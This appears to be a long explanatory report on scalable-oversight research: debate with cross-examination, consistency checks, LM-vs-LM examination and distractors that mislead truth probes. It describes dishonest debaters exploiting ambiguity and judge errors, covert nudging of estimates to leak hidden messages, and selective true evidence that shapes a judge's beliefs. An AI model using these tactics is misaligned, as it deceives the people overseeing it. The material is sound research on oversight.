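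By a standard theorem, every PSPACE question has an equivalent formula of the kind in the last row. If Alice chooses the ∃ statements and Bob the ∀ statements, the formula is true exactly when Alice can win against any opponent. So if both play perfectly, the winner has the right answer, and a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

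### Why have an opponent at all?

In theory, one untrusted system can do as much as two. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a single prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true statement in PSPACE. The proof converts the question into algebra and has the checker test the prover's claims at random points. This requires an exact mathematical definition of the task, so the method fails when some steps depend on human judgement. For example, nobody can turn a person's opinion of a contract clause into a polynomial. In debate, the judge only has to give an opinion on an ordinary clause.

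Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show that one prover is enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning it would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements changed. The judge can then rely on spot checks.

If 700 of the 1,000 maths solutions are correct, the claim that most of them are correct is robust, and a supervisor could test it on a random sample without an opponent. The claim that a contract contains no harmful clause isn't robust, because a single bad clause makes it false and a random sample will probably miss that clause. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can handle every non-robust computation. An opponent is most useful for these tasks because it can say where to look.

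### Ambiguity, and the prime number counted twice

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with people as both debaters and judges. The 2020 *Writeup* by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describes debates on short physics puzzles that confuse most people, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

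Free-form debates didn't work, even with bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject by asking new ones. The researchers then imposed a structure much like the halving game. Each debater built an argument from a few short claims, the opponent objected to one, and the next round covered only that objection.

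This revealed a more basic problem. A debater with 250 characters can't define every term, and a dishonest one can use a vague term in two ways. Suppose the argument is "X is true, and X implies Y, so Y is true", where X can be read either as a true claim that doesn't imply Y or as a false claim that does. When the honest debater attacks either premise, the dishonest one adopts the reading that makes that premise true.

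In the iceberg debates, one side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase.

The write-up also gives a simpler example, using the four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A dishonest debater says there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater can name 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent challenges the lower half, or 5 and 7 if the opponent challenges the upper half. Each half looks right on its own, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

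| Where 5 belongs | Primes from 0 to 5 | Primes from 5 to 10 | The false part of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | "Two between 5 and 10" |
| Upper half only | 2, 3 | 5, 7 | "Three between 0 and 5" |
| Both halves | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | "So there are five in total" |

Every reading of "between" makes some part of the argument false, so the honest debater can win once the dishonest debater commits to one. But asking what the word means mid-debate is too late, because the dishonest debater then knows which half of the argument is being challenged and can choose a reading that makes that half true.

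Cross-examination solves this by putting the question to an earlier copy of the debater:

1. The questioner picks something that the opponent wrote earlier and writes a question about it, of at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the opponent from the moment just after it wrote that text. The copy knows nothing about what happened later.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters.
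4. The questioner can repeat this a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.

In the primes debate, the copy defines "between 5 and 10" as greater than 5 and at most 10. This definition commits the debater to the first row of the table, so the opponent attacks the upper half, where the only prime is 7. If the copies give different definitions, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

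People can't make copies of themselves, so Barnes and colleagues suggested substitutes. For example, each debater could have a partner who waits outside the room and answers questions based on the earlier part of the transcript. They thought cross-examination helped in practice, but they gave a few worked examples as evidence and didn't report measured accuracy. Experiments in which language models ask the questions come later in the report.

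### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends what debate can settle in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of questions where a computer can check a "yes" answer in exponential time, given a solution that may be exponentially long. It contains all of PSPACE, and computer scientists believe it is larger.

For example, suppose the question is whether each point in a network can be coloured red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The network has 2¹⁰⁰ points, and a short program describes it by computing, for any two points, whether a line joins them. A full colouring would be too long for anyone to write down or read.

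Suppose no such colouring exists, but Alice claims to have one. If the judge asks her about one point and then its neighbour, she can make up two different colours. She can keep improvising because she remembers her earlier answers.

Isolated copies of Alice can't do this. Each sees one question and doesn't know what Bob has asked the others, so they can be sure of agreeing only if they follow a colouring fixed in advance. Every colouring of this network gives the two ends of some line the same colour. Bob finds such a line, asks a different copy about each end, and shows the judge that both said, for example, "red". If the copies aren't following a fixed colouring, Bob can ask several of them about the same point until two disagree.

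This idea comes from multi-prover interactive proofs, in which a checker questions two provers who can't talk to each other, much as a detective interviews suspects in separate rooms. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that such a checker can settle any question in NEXP in polynomial time. Their checker has no opponent to point out a contradiction, so the proof uses algebra to make random questions likely to expose a lie. As in Shamir's result, the algebra breaks down once human judgement is involved. Barnes and colleagues' version works with human judgement too, because an opponent finds the contradiction.

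Bob, however, has to find one bad line in a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points and predict what Alice's copies will answer. The argument assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, because they are copies of each other. One reader of the write-up objected that copies assigned different sides might each spend their effort on their own side. Someone replied that both debaters could run on the same internal activations, but nobody in the discussion had tested this.

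### Limiting the work of the honest side

No real system can do unlimited computation, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) sets a stricter requirement. The honest debater must be able to win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limit, and the judge must do far less work than either debater.

Their simplest protocol has three steps:

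1. Alice writes out every step of the work behind her answer.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step, along with the earlier ones it depends on, and rules on it alone.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the work once himself. He has no error to point to if every step is right. For work of *T* steps, each debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* operations, but the number of questions a human must answer doesn't grow with *T*. So a rater could help train a model on an entire contract by reading a few of its sentences.

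Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call this cross-examination too, although Bob doesn't ask Alice anything. The written record serves the same purpose as the isolated copies, because Alice has to commit to every detail before she knows which one Bob will attack.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little a judge needs to read. Suppose the work consists of a million logical operations. The judge reads the 20 bits Bob needs to name one of them, then three more to check it (two inputs and an output), for a total of 23. This is close to the minimum, because if an answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read about 20 bits in any protocol. The analysis again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether a judge could read so little in debates between real language models.

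People often disagree, so the 2023 paper also covers judgements that vary between raters. One of its examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review should leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, so Alice has to estimate what share of raters would call a particular study flawed. Suppose she says three-quarters. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

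If Bob doesn't object, a random number decides whether the review counts the study as flawed, using the probability Alice stated. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number, and they combine the two numbers so that neither debater can rig the result.

For this version to work, the conclusion mustn't be too sensitive to individual judgements. If the probability behind each judgement shifts by at most *δ*, the probability of the conclusion must shift by at most *K* times *δ*. The number of ratings then grows with *K*² and doesn't depend on the length of the work, but it can still be very large. With *K* equal to 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge would collect about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version could presumably use far fewer, but the theorem doesn't show that human oversight would take little work.

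These guarantees apply only to work that a person could check in full, given enough time. They also require Bob to find the bad step, but the argument may be obfuscated, so that neither debater can locate the flaw. Prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol designed to avoid that problem, drops counterarguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists bringing back counterarguments and cross-examination as an open problem.

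### Consistency fixes the story, and the judge tests it

Suppose every isolated copy of Alice says that 15 is prime. The copies agree, and more questions will only produce more agreement. Their agreement shows that Alice has one fixed story, which could still be false. The judge finds that it is false by checking that 15 is 3 times 5.

CCS and ICM have no such check, so they could reproduce a teacher's mistakes in marking the 1,000 solutions. In a debate, Bob could point to a line of algebra that the teacher got wrong, and the judge would reject the teacher's marking if the judge could see the mistake.

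The judge's check isn't enough without consistency either. In the primes example, a judge who looked at each half separately would find nothing wrong, because each count is right on some reading of "between". Small checks add up to a sound argument only if the words keep the same meaning throughout. Debate with cross-examination therefore already combines consistency pressure with a weak judge.

Debate with cross-examination lets the judge decide without seeing most of the argument, but it makes mistakes about single steps more serious, because the debaters choose which step the judge sees. If a judge is wrong on 1% of steps, an argument of 1,000 steps contains about ten that the judge would get wrong, and a dishonest debater only has to steer the debate to one of them. A judge who is 99% accurate on random steps could therefore decide most debates wrongly when the dishonest debater knows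 where the judge's errors are.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats human judgements as a weak point of debate, since they come at the ends of the argument's branches and everything above depends on them. The caffeine protocol allows for raters who disagree. It doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share, because it defines the right answer as the share of raters who would agree with the claim. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can succeed when the judge is wrong about some steps.

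### Trick questions and honest slips

Cross-examination can also penalize honest debaters. In the version for human players, a partner stands in for the isolated copy. One reader who replied to Barnes and colleagues suggested asking both partners the same yes-or-no question and making their team lose outright if the answers differ. But the same reader noted that an opponent could ask something obscure and irrelevant, such as a harder version of whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there, and two honest partners might easily disagree.

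It can also be hard to decide whether two answers contradict each other. If one partner says "dog" and the other says "canine", the difference usually doesn't matter, but sometimes it might, so someone has to judge. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem, but then partners can agree by always saying "yes". Flipping the question at random for one of them would catch this, unless they can tell which version they have.

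Honest copies can also differ by accident, and letting the questioner choose which answer to show makes this worse. If an honest model gives a careless answer 5% of the time, at least one of ten answers will be careless about 40% of the time. The judge would then see a contradiction caused only by chance. Showing the judge all ten answers would largely fix this, because the judge could distinguish a likely slip (one odd answer against nine matching ones) from likely evasion (an even split).

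Barnes and colleagues had two worries of their own about training:

- **Training may never settle down.** Copies of a debater have to match one another while staying unpredictable to the opponent, who is also a copy. The researchers compare this to two teams playing rock-paper-scissors, where all the players are identical and teammates must make the same move without a secret signal. Anything that helps teammates coordinate also helps their opponents to predict them, and the researchers think that the game has no equilibrium.
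- **Verdicts may not reward partial honesty.** The rules tell the judge to assume that one debater is completely honest. Early in training both may be lying, and if the judge only reliably favours complete honesty, a debater gains little by lying somewhat less.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even if the right side wins, the debate may also affect the judge's other beliefs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a hypothetical debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the honest debater can prove it in many ways. The debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so it picks true evidence that suggests this. The verdict is correct and no statement is false, but the judge leaves with a belief about the cause that nobody has debated.

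They analyse this in the protocol from the caffeine example. Alice's probability estimates don't have to be exact, so she can nudge each one slightly up or down to signal a hidden message. If the nudges are small enough, her chance of winning changes by little more than one percentage point. The leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the nudge and *T* is the number of rounds, until the whole message has leaked.

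With the published constants and *K* equal to 1, a safe nudge is smaller than 1/2,400, so it takes about six million rounds before the theorem guarantees that most of the message gets through. Ordinary selection of evidence, as in the bridge example, seems more pressing because it could work in a single paragraph.

Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which lets Bob challenge Alice's average error over a run of recent rounds as well as her individual estimates. Averaging cancels most random errors but not nudges in one direction. A run of 100 rounds can reveal nudges about ten times smaller than a single round can, but the judge has to do more checking. With this rule, a debater who keeps nudging by a detectable amount wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a correct claim still wins at least three in five. The remedy doesn't help in the bridge debate, because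 it tests for errors in Alice's estimates and there are none.

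## Is it better to search for contradictions or to score a fixed set of them?

CCS and ICM test relations that researchers write down in advance, whereas a cross-examiner chooses each question based on the answers so far. Fixed checks are easy to run and to train on, but a system can pass many of them while knowing very little. A search can find contradictions that nobody thought to list, but it takes more work and depends on a skilled examiner.

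Suppose an AI system has made 1,000 statements and exactly two of them contradict each other. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so checking 1,000 random pairs finds the contradiction about 0.2% of the time. It takes about 250,000 checks to have an even chance of finding it. If the contradiction needs three statements ("A is taller than B", "B is taller than C", "C is taller than A"), checking pairs never finds it, and there are about 166 million triples to check.

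Where a written rule applies, it reduces the number of comparisons needed. With four solutions to each of 250 maths problems, the rule about conflicting answers covers six pairs per problem, or 1,500 in all, which a program can compare almost instantly. But the rule misses the conflict if one solution uses a formula that a solution to a different problem implicitly denies. A questioner who suspects the formula can ask about it directly.

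### What a fixed list measures

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give fixed checks a general form. If some inputs stand in a relation *P* that a person can verify, the model's outputs must stand in a matching relation *Q*:

$$P(x_1,x_2,\ldots)\implies Q(f(x_1),f(x_2),\ldots)$$

For example, the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by 2032 can't be smaller than the number by 2028. If two answers break this rule, at least one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right ones.

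Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a forecaster's inconsistency by how much money a bettor could make from it. Unlike a pass-or-fail check, this distinguishes small inconsistencies from large ones. The forecaster's probabilities serve as prices, which the bettor can move. Moving a price from *p* to *p′* earns log *p′* − log *p* dollars if the event happens and log(1 − *p′*) − log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

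Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its negation. The bettor moves both prices to 50%. If the event happens, the bettor loses 18.2 cents on the first price and gains 22.3 on the second, for a profit of 4.1 cents. The profit is the same if the event doesn't happen. For a forecast *a* of an event and *b* of its negation, the general formula is

$$V(a,b)=-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

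| Event | Negation | Distance of the sum from 100% | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0 cents |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.0 cents |
| 89% | 1% | 10 points | 5.7 cents |
| 60% | 60% | 20 points | 4.1 cents |

The second and third rows miss 100% by the same amount, but the third costs more because errors near certainty are more serious. Paleka and colleagues count a cost of one cent or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed more than half of its negation checks.

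They applied ten such checks to forecasters built from eight language models, then compared the violations with the forecasters' Brier scores (the average squared error of their probabilities). A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The table shows five of the ten checks.

| Check | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, news questions | Does answering 50% to everything pass? |
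|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| "Both" has a probability within the limits that the two events' own probabilities allow | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes three of their checks, but by their definitions it passes seven of the ten. It fails the two conditional-probability checks in the last rows, which correlate most strongly with accuracy. Some of that correlation probably arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and the sample of forecasters was small.

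Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, despite the correlation. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini logically related questions and replaced its forecasts with the bettor's corrected prices. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar with GPT-4. A prompt that told it to consider the opposite question cut serious negation failures from 10.9% to 2.9%, while serious paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

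More recent work has made the lists longer and more varied. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) has a model give an example of a concept and later judge whether the example is valid, or write a correct answer with flawed reasoning and then judge both. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) prompts a model for two sets of explanations, one assuming a claim is true and the other assuming it is false. A model that has learned that Canberra is Australia's capital should name Canberra in both sets, but a model that has firmly learned the wrong answer, Sydney, could be just as consistent.

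The simplest fixed check is to repeat the same task. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that AI agents that behaved consistently across runs were generally right more often, but the reverse was true on hard tasks. Of 61 cases in which a model was consistent on a hard task, automatic scoring marked 52 wrong. About 30% of those 52 were scoring mistakes, so roughly 36 of the 61 were actually wrong.

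### Random and directed search on the same chess engine

Researchers can also keep the relation fixed and search for inputs that break it. Fluri and colleagues did this with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If there are no pawns and no castling, turning the board around doesn't change who should win, so Leela's score should stay the same.

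They first tried 50,000 random positions. For the directed search, they started with 1,000 random positions and selected those whose evaluation changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. They swapped pieces between the selected boards, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. They restarted with new positions until they had again examined 50,000.

| Change in Leela's evaluation | Random search | Directed search, range over three runs |
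|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |

In the last row, random search found about 5 positions and directed search found between 40 and 100. But directed search found fewer small failures, because it concentrates on the worst ones. We therefore can't use its results to estimate how often Leela is wrong on ordinary boards; that requires a random sample.

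Random checks also become less useful as systems improve. When Leela searched eight times as many positions per evaluation, its failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If mistakes keep getting rarer, a supervisor will need more random checks to find one.

A second experiment used a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact in the case changed the model's decision only when its predicted probability was already close to 50%. Fluri and colleagues then reworded the fact that was most important according to the model's internal attention weights. This reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. Choosing the fact this way was much more effective, but it required access to the model's internals.

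### A market full of contradiction-hunters

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a theoretical model of what would happen if the search covered every kind of incoherence that an efficient method could find. It describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

Each day the reasoner publishes a price for a share in every statement, and the share pays $1 if the statement is true. A separate process, such as a theorem prover, gradually releases proofs. Traders are programs that read the prices so far and place orders. A trader's running time on day *n* must be polynomial in *n*.

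Suppose nobody has yet run a program that outputs a single number, and the reasoner prices "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. The two statements can't both be true, so the trader will owe at most $1 and keep at least 20 cents. One such mistake doesn't matter much, but if the reasoner keeps making it for other programs, the trader's profits grow without limit.

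The formal criterion rules this out. Let *Tᵢ* be a trader's order on day *i*, and let 𝕎 be an assignment of "true" and "false" to all statements that the proofs released by day *n* haven't excluded. The trader exploits the reasoner if the possible values of its holdings,

$$\mathbb{W}\left(T_1+T_2+\cdots+T_n\right)\quad\text{over all }n\text{ and all such }\mathbb{W},$$

have a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded loss for an unbounded gain. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it.

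Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, gives them budgets and combines their orders, with less weight on traders further down the list. On day *n* it looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the truth turns out, so its gains add up to less than $1 over all time. Such prices always exist because the rules require traders to adjust their orders continuously as prices change, without jumping from buying to selling.

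Several guarantees follow from this one criterion:

- **Prices settle down.** If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- **Prices become coherent in the limit.** For example, if A implies B, the final price of A is no higher than that of B.
- **The reasoner learns patterns before the proofs arrive.** If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, it learns to give about 10% to the claim that a particular one is 7.

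The algorithm is far too slow to use. There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for a good answer. If there were, anyone could test whether a statement is provable by waiting that long and checking whether its price had risen close to $1. Logicians have shown that no program can decide provability for every statement in a reasonably expressive system.

Proofs determine what the shares are worth, so the model doesn't show that coherence alone leads to truth. If the axioms neither prove nor disprove a statement, its final price stays strictly between $0 and $1. No theorem prover can settle bets on a contract or a historical claim, so a practical cross-examiner needs some other source of verdicts.

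### When one language model questions another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri et al., 2023) tested a simple version of cross-examination. One model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. An examiner, which may be the same model with a different prompt, asks questions about the claim. After reading the answers, it can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. It then decides whether the claim is correct.

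They tested this on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. The table shows F1 scores for detecting false claims when GPT-3 played both roles. The second column shows what an examiner would score by rejecting every claim, calculated from how often GPT-3 was wrong.

| Dataset | Reject everything | No follow-up questions | One full examination | Majority of three examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
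| LAMA | 33.6 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 79.3 |
| TriviaQA | 41.0 | 71.1 | 72.1 | 77.2 |
| Natural Questions | 66.6 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 78.0 |
| PopQA | 71.9 | 68.3 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

Examination clearly worked on the first two datasets. On PopQA, where GPT-3 was usually wrong, a single examination hardly beat rejecting every answer. LLaMA-7B, a weaker examinee, got 75% of PopQA wrong. Rejecting all its answers would have scored 85.8, higher than the 82.5 scored by taking the majority of three examinations.

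The benefit of choosing questions adaptively is also smaller than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They say follow-up questions are important because removing them lowers F1 by roughly 6 to 10 points, but they are comparing against the majority of three examinations. The three differ only in their sampled follow-up questions, so without follow-ups there is little reason to run more than one. Removing follow-ups lowers F1 by only 0.2 to 3.9 points compared with one full examination, so most of the gain seems to come from examining the claim three times.

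These are old models, and the format also helped the examinee, which could see its earlier answers and keep later ones consistent with them. The 2020 cross-examination protocol removes that advantage by using isolated copies.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game that makes this problem easy to see. One model secretly picks one of ten numbers, and another tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Four well-chosen questions are enough to identify the number. But a model that never picked a number can give any answers that leave at least one candidate, and the transcript will look consistent.

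*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) generates questions about a model's explanations. In one example, a guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and another hands out flyers. Asked who is giving, the model chooses the guest with the flyers, but its explanation says the donor is giving items. Cross-Examiner breaks the question and explanation into short facts, looks for facts that connect to one of the answer options, and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether donating items implies giving items. The explanation implies "yes", so a "no" would contradict it.

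Villa and colleagues measured the quality of the questions, not how many contradictions they exposed. Human raters gave top marks to 45.0% of questions (18 of 40) from the best version of Cross-Examiner and 38.3% (23 of 60) from the best version that relied on a language model alone. The questions covered only 20 explanations, so this difference is weak evidence that the first version is better. Cross-Examiner's clearer advantage was that it more often produced no usable question instead of a poor one, and software can filter out those failures.

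### The examiner has to know what to ask

In one exchange from *LM vs LM*, the examinee's claim is that an octahedron has eight vertices. Its answer to the examiner's question about the number of vertices repeats that number and adds that three edges meet at each vertex. The claim and the answer are consistent with each other, but both are wrong, because an octahedron has six vertices with four edges at each.

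Suppose a model answers that an octahedron has eight vertices, with three edges meeting at each. An examiner who knows some geometry could ask how many faces it has, and the name gives the answer, eight. Eight vertices with three edges each make 12 edges, because each edge joins two vertices. By Euler's formula, vertices minus edges plus faces must equal 2, but 8 − 12 + 8 is 4. Asking the original question again would probably never have revealed this contradiction.

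Recent models are much better at recognising a contradiction when they are shown all its parts. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models sets of relations between places that couldn't all be true. GPT-4o noticed the contradiction in 15% of 380 cases, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 99%. But an examiner still has to ask the questions that bring the conflicting answers together.

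Training an examiner to find contradictions can also teach it to cause them. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) trained question-writing models against particular targets. Against Qwen-8B, all the resulting two-question attacks followed one pattern. The first question contradicted the target's answer, and the second accused the target of changing its story, often adding "Are you trying to trick me". If a model changes its answer in response, we learn that it is easily pressured, but not that its first answer was false. An examiner's reward should therefore depend on questions that an honest, well-informed witness could answer without trouble.

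### Which answer is false?

Fixed checks have a large practical advantage for training. The CCS loss is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to each of the probe's weights would affect the loss and adjust them all at once. A cross-examination ends in a written verdict, so training on it usually requires slower trial-and-error methods. It also takes more computation to run. Cross-examination in *LM vs LM* took six or seven questions per claim on average, so examining 1,000 claims three times would take about 20,000 questions and as many answers.

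Paleka and colleagues suggest two compromises. Training could use a random selection of checks for each question, which would make it harder to satisfy one check trivially. Or an adversary could choose the checks it expects the forecaster to fail. The second seems more promising for capable systems, whose remaining contradictions may be rare, but measuring how often the system is wrong would still require a separate random sample.

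Neither approach identifies which of two contradictory answers is false. In the octahedron example, Euler's formula shows that the numbers can't all be right, but we need to know something about octahedra to tell that the face count is correct. In *LM vs LM*, the examiner makes this decision, and it may share the examinee's mistake when both are the same model.

A supervisor can make the decision instead, and the search makes their job much easier by narrowing 1,000 maths solutions to two that conflict. If the first one they check is correct, the other must be wrong. If the first is wrong, the second may be wrong too and needs its own check. A supervisor with time for twenty checks could therefore settle between ten and twenty separate conflicts.

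## What does a consistency method find when another feature stands out more than truth?

A set of labels can be consistent and still track something other than truth. CCS and ICM rely on truth being the most salient feature of the data. When researchers add a more salient feature, or choose data that already has one, these methods often label the data by that feature instead, and this doesn't show in their own scores.

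### Why the CCS loss can't single out truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) first stated this problem in full, although earlier critics had raised parts of it. The paper proved that the CCS loss, which rewards opposite and confident scores for the two halves of a contrast pair, has no special connection to truth.

Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, and let *h* be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it doesn't. For the 1,000 maths solutions, *h* could be 1 whenever a solution runs to more than 100 words. Now imagine a probe that gives *h* to the "Yes" statement and 1 − *h* to the "No" statement. Its loss is

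$$L=\left[h-\left(1-(1-h)\right)\right]^2+\min(h,\,1-h)^2=0$$

The first term is zero because it reduces to *h* − *h*, and the second is zero because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. No probe can do better, even though this one only detects which solutions are long.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem starts from an already trained probe. Suppose the probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", so it answers "yes". Replacing each score with 1 minus itself gives 0.2 and 0.9, and the answer becomes "no". The total is still 0.1 away from 1, and each score is as close to 0 or 1 as before. The loss is therefore unchanged, at least in the symmetrical version they use, which treats confidence near 0 and near 1 alike. As we saw earlier, flipping every answer at once gives two ways to label the data. But this flip can be applied to each question separately, so 1,000 questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings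 with the same loss.

These theorems show only that such probes exist. CCS uses a linear probe, which may be unable to compute most of these labellings, and training may never find the others. Which labelling CCS finds in practice depends on which ones are easy to find in the model's activations, and that has to be tested by experiment.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of half of a set of film review prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. They trained 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods with no consistency rule, principal component analysis (PCA)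 and k-means clustering, also picked up the added word.

This result is puzzling at first, because both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word. A probe that detected "Banana" would give both halves the same score and have a high loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model may also represent the combination of the word and the answer:

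| End of the statement | Combined feature |
|---|---|
| "positive", Banana | +1 |
| "negative", Banana | −1 |
| "positive", Shed | −1 |
| "negative", Shed | +1 |

The combined feature flips between the two halves of every pair, as the loss requires. CCS's usual normalisation doesn't remove it, because its average is already zero among the "positive" statements and among the "negative" ones. A probe that tracks this feature will label every Banana prompt "positive" and every Shed prompt "negative".

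Real text rarely ends with a random word, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural distraction. Their prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers. The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's actual sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her view emphatically.

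Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe that predicts Alice's opinion may only detect whether the word she used matches the word in the answer, rather than a representation of her beliefs. Either way, the probe fails someone who wants to know about the film review.

In a third experiment, the task was to identify a text's topic. Alice gave no opinion on that text, but the prompt's worked examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for new texts about companies while doing well on other topics. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result on three other models. They also found that Alice's stated opinion was often a distraction, but a weaker one than in the original study. The random-word result replicated much better, so it is probably the most reliable of the three.

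### Tests on more methods and more natural data

The remaining question was whether this was peculiar to CCS. Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 base models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Some methods prompted the model with no examples, with randomly labelled examples or with bootstrapped labels. Others used probes, including CCS, PCA and random directions. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a probe on correct labels for an easy task and then applies it to a harder one. The easy task here was judging which of two numbers is larger.

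Their first test used school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions at random, and the model then had to choose the better solution.

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt said that a professor had given the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
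| Punctuation | The solution gained extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement did the most harm because it is the most salient of the three. This is plausible, but they inferred salience from the results and didn't measure it separately. A professor's answer is also normally good evidence, so some of the drop may reflect reasonable trust in a source that the researchers had made worthless.

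That excuse doesn't apply to the next dataset, LIAR, which contains political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers mostly matched its leaning, as they should. When the prompt asked whether it was factually correct, almost every method's answers still matched leaning better than correctness. The only exceptions were ensembles of PCA probes, one of the remedies discussed below.

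A set of online comments gave a similar result. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched its toxicity about as well as its explicitness, or better. This time bootstrapping was the exception, and the PCA ensembles failed. The method that worked depended on the dataset, so it would be hard to choose the right one in advance.

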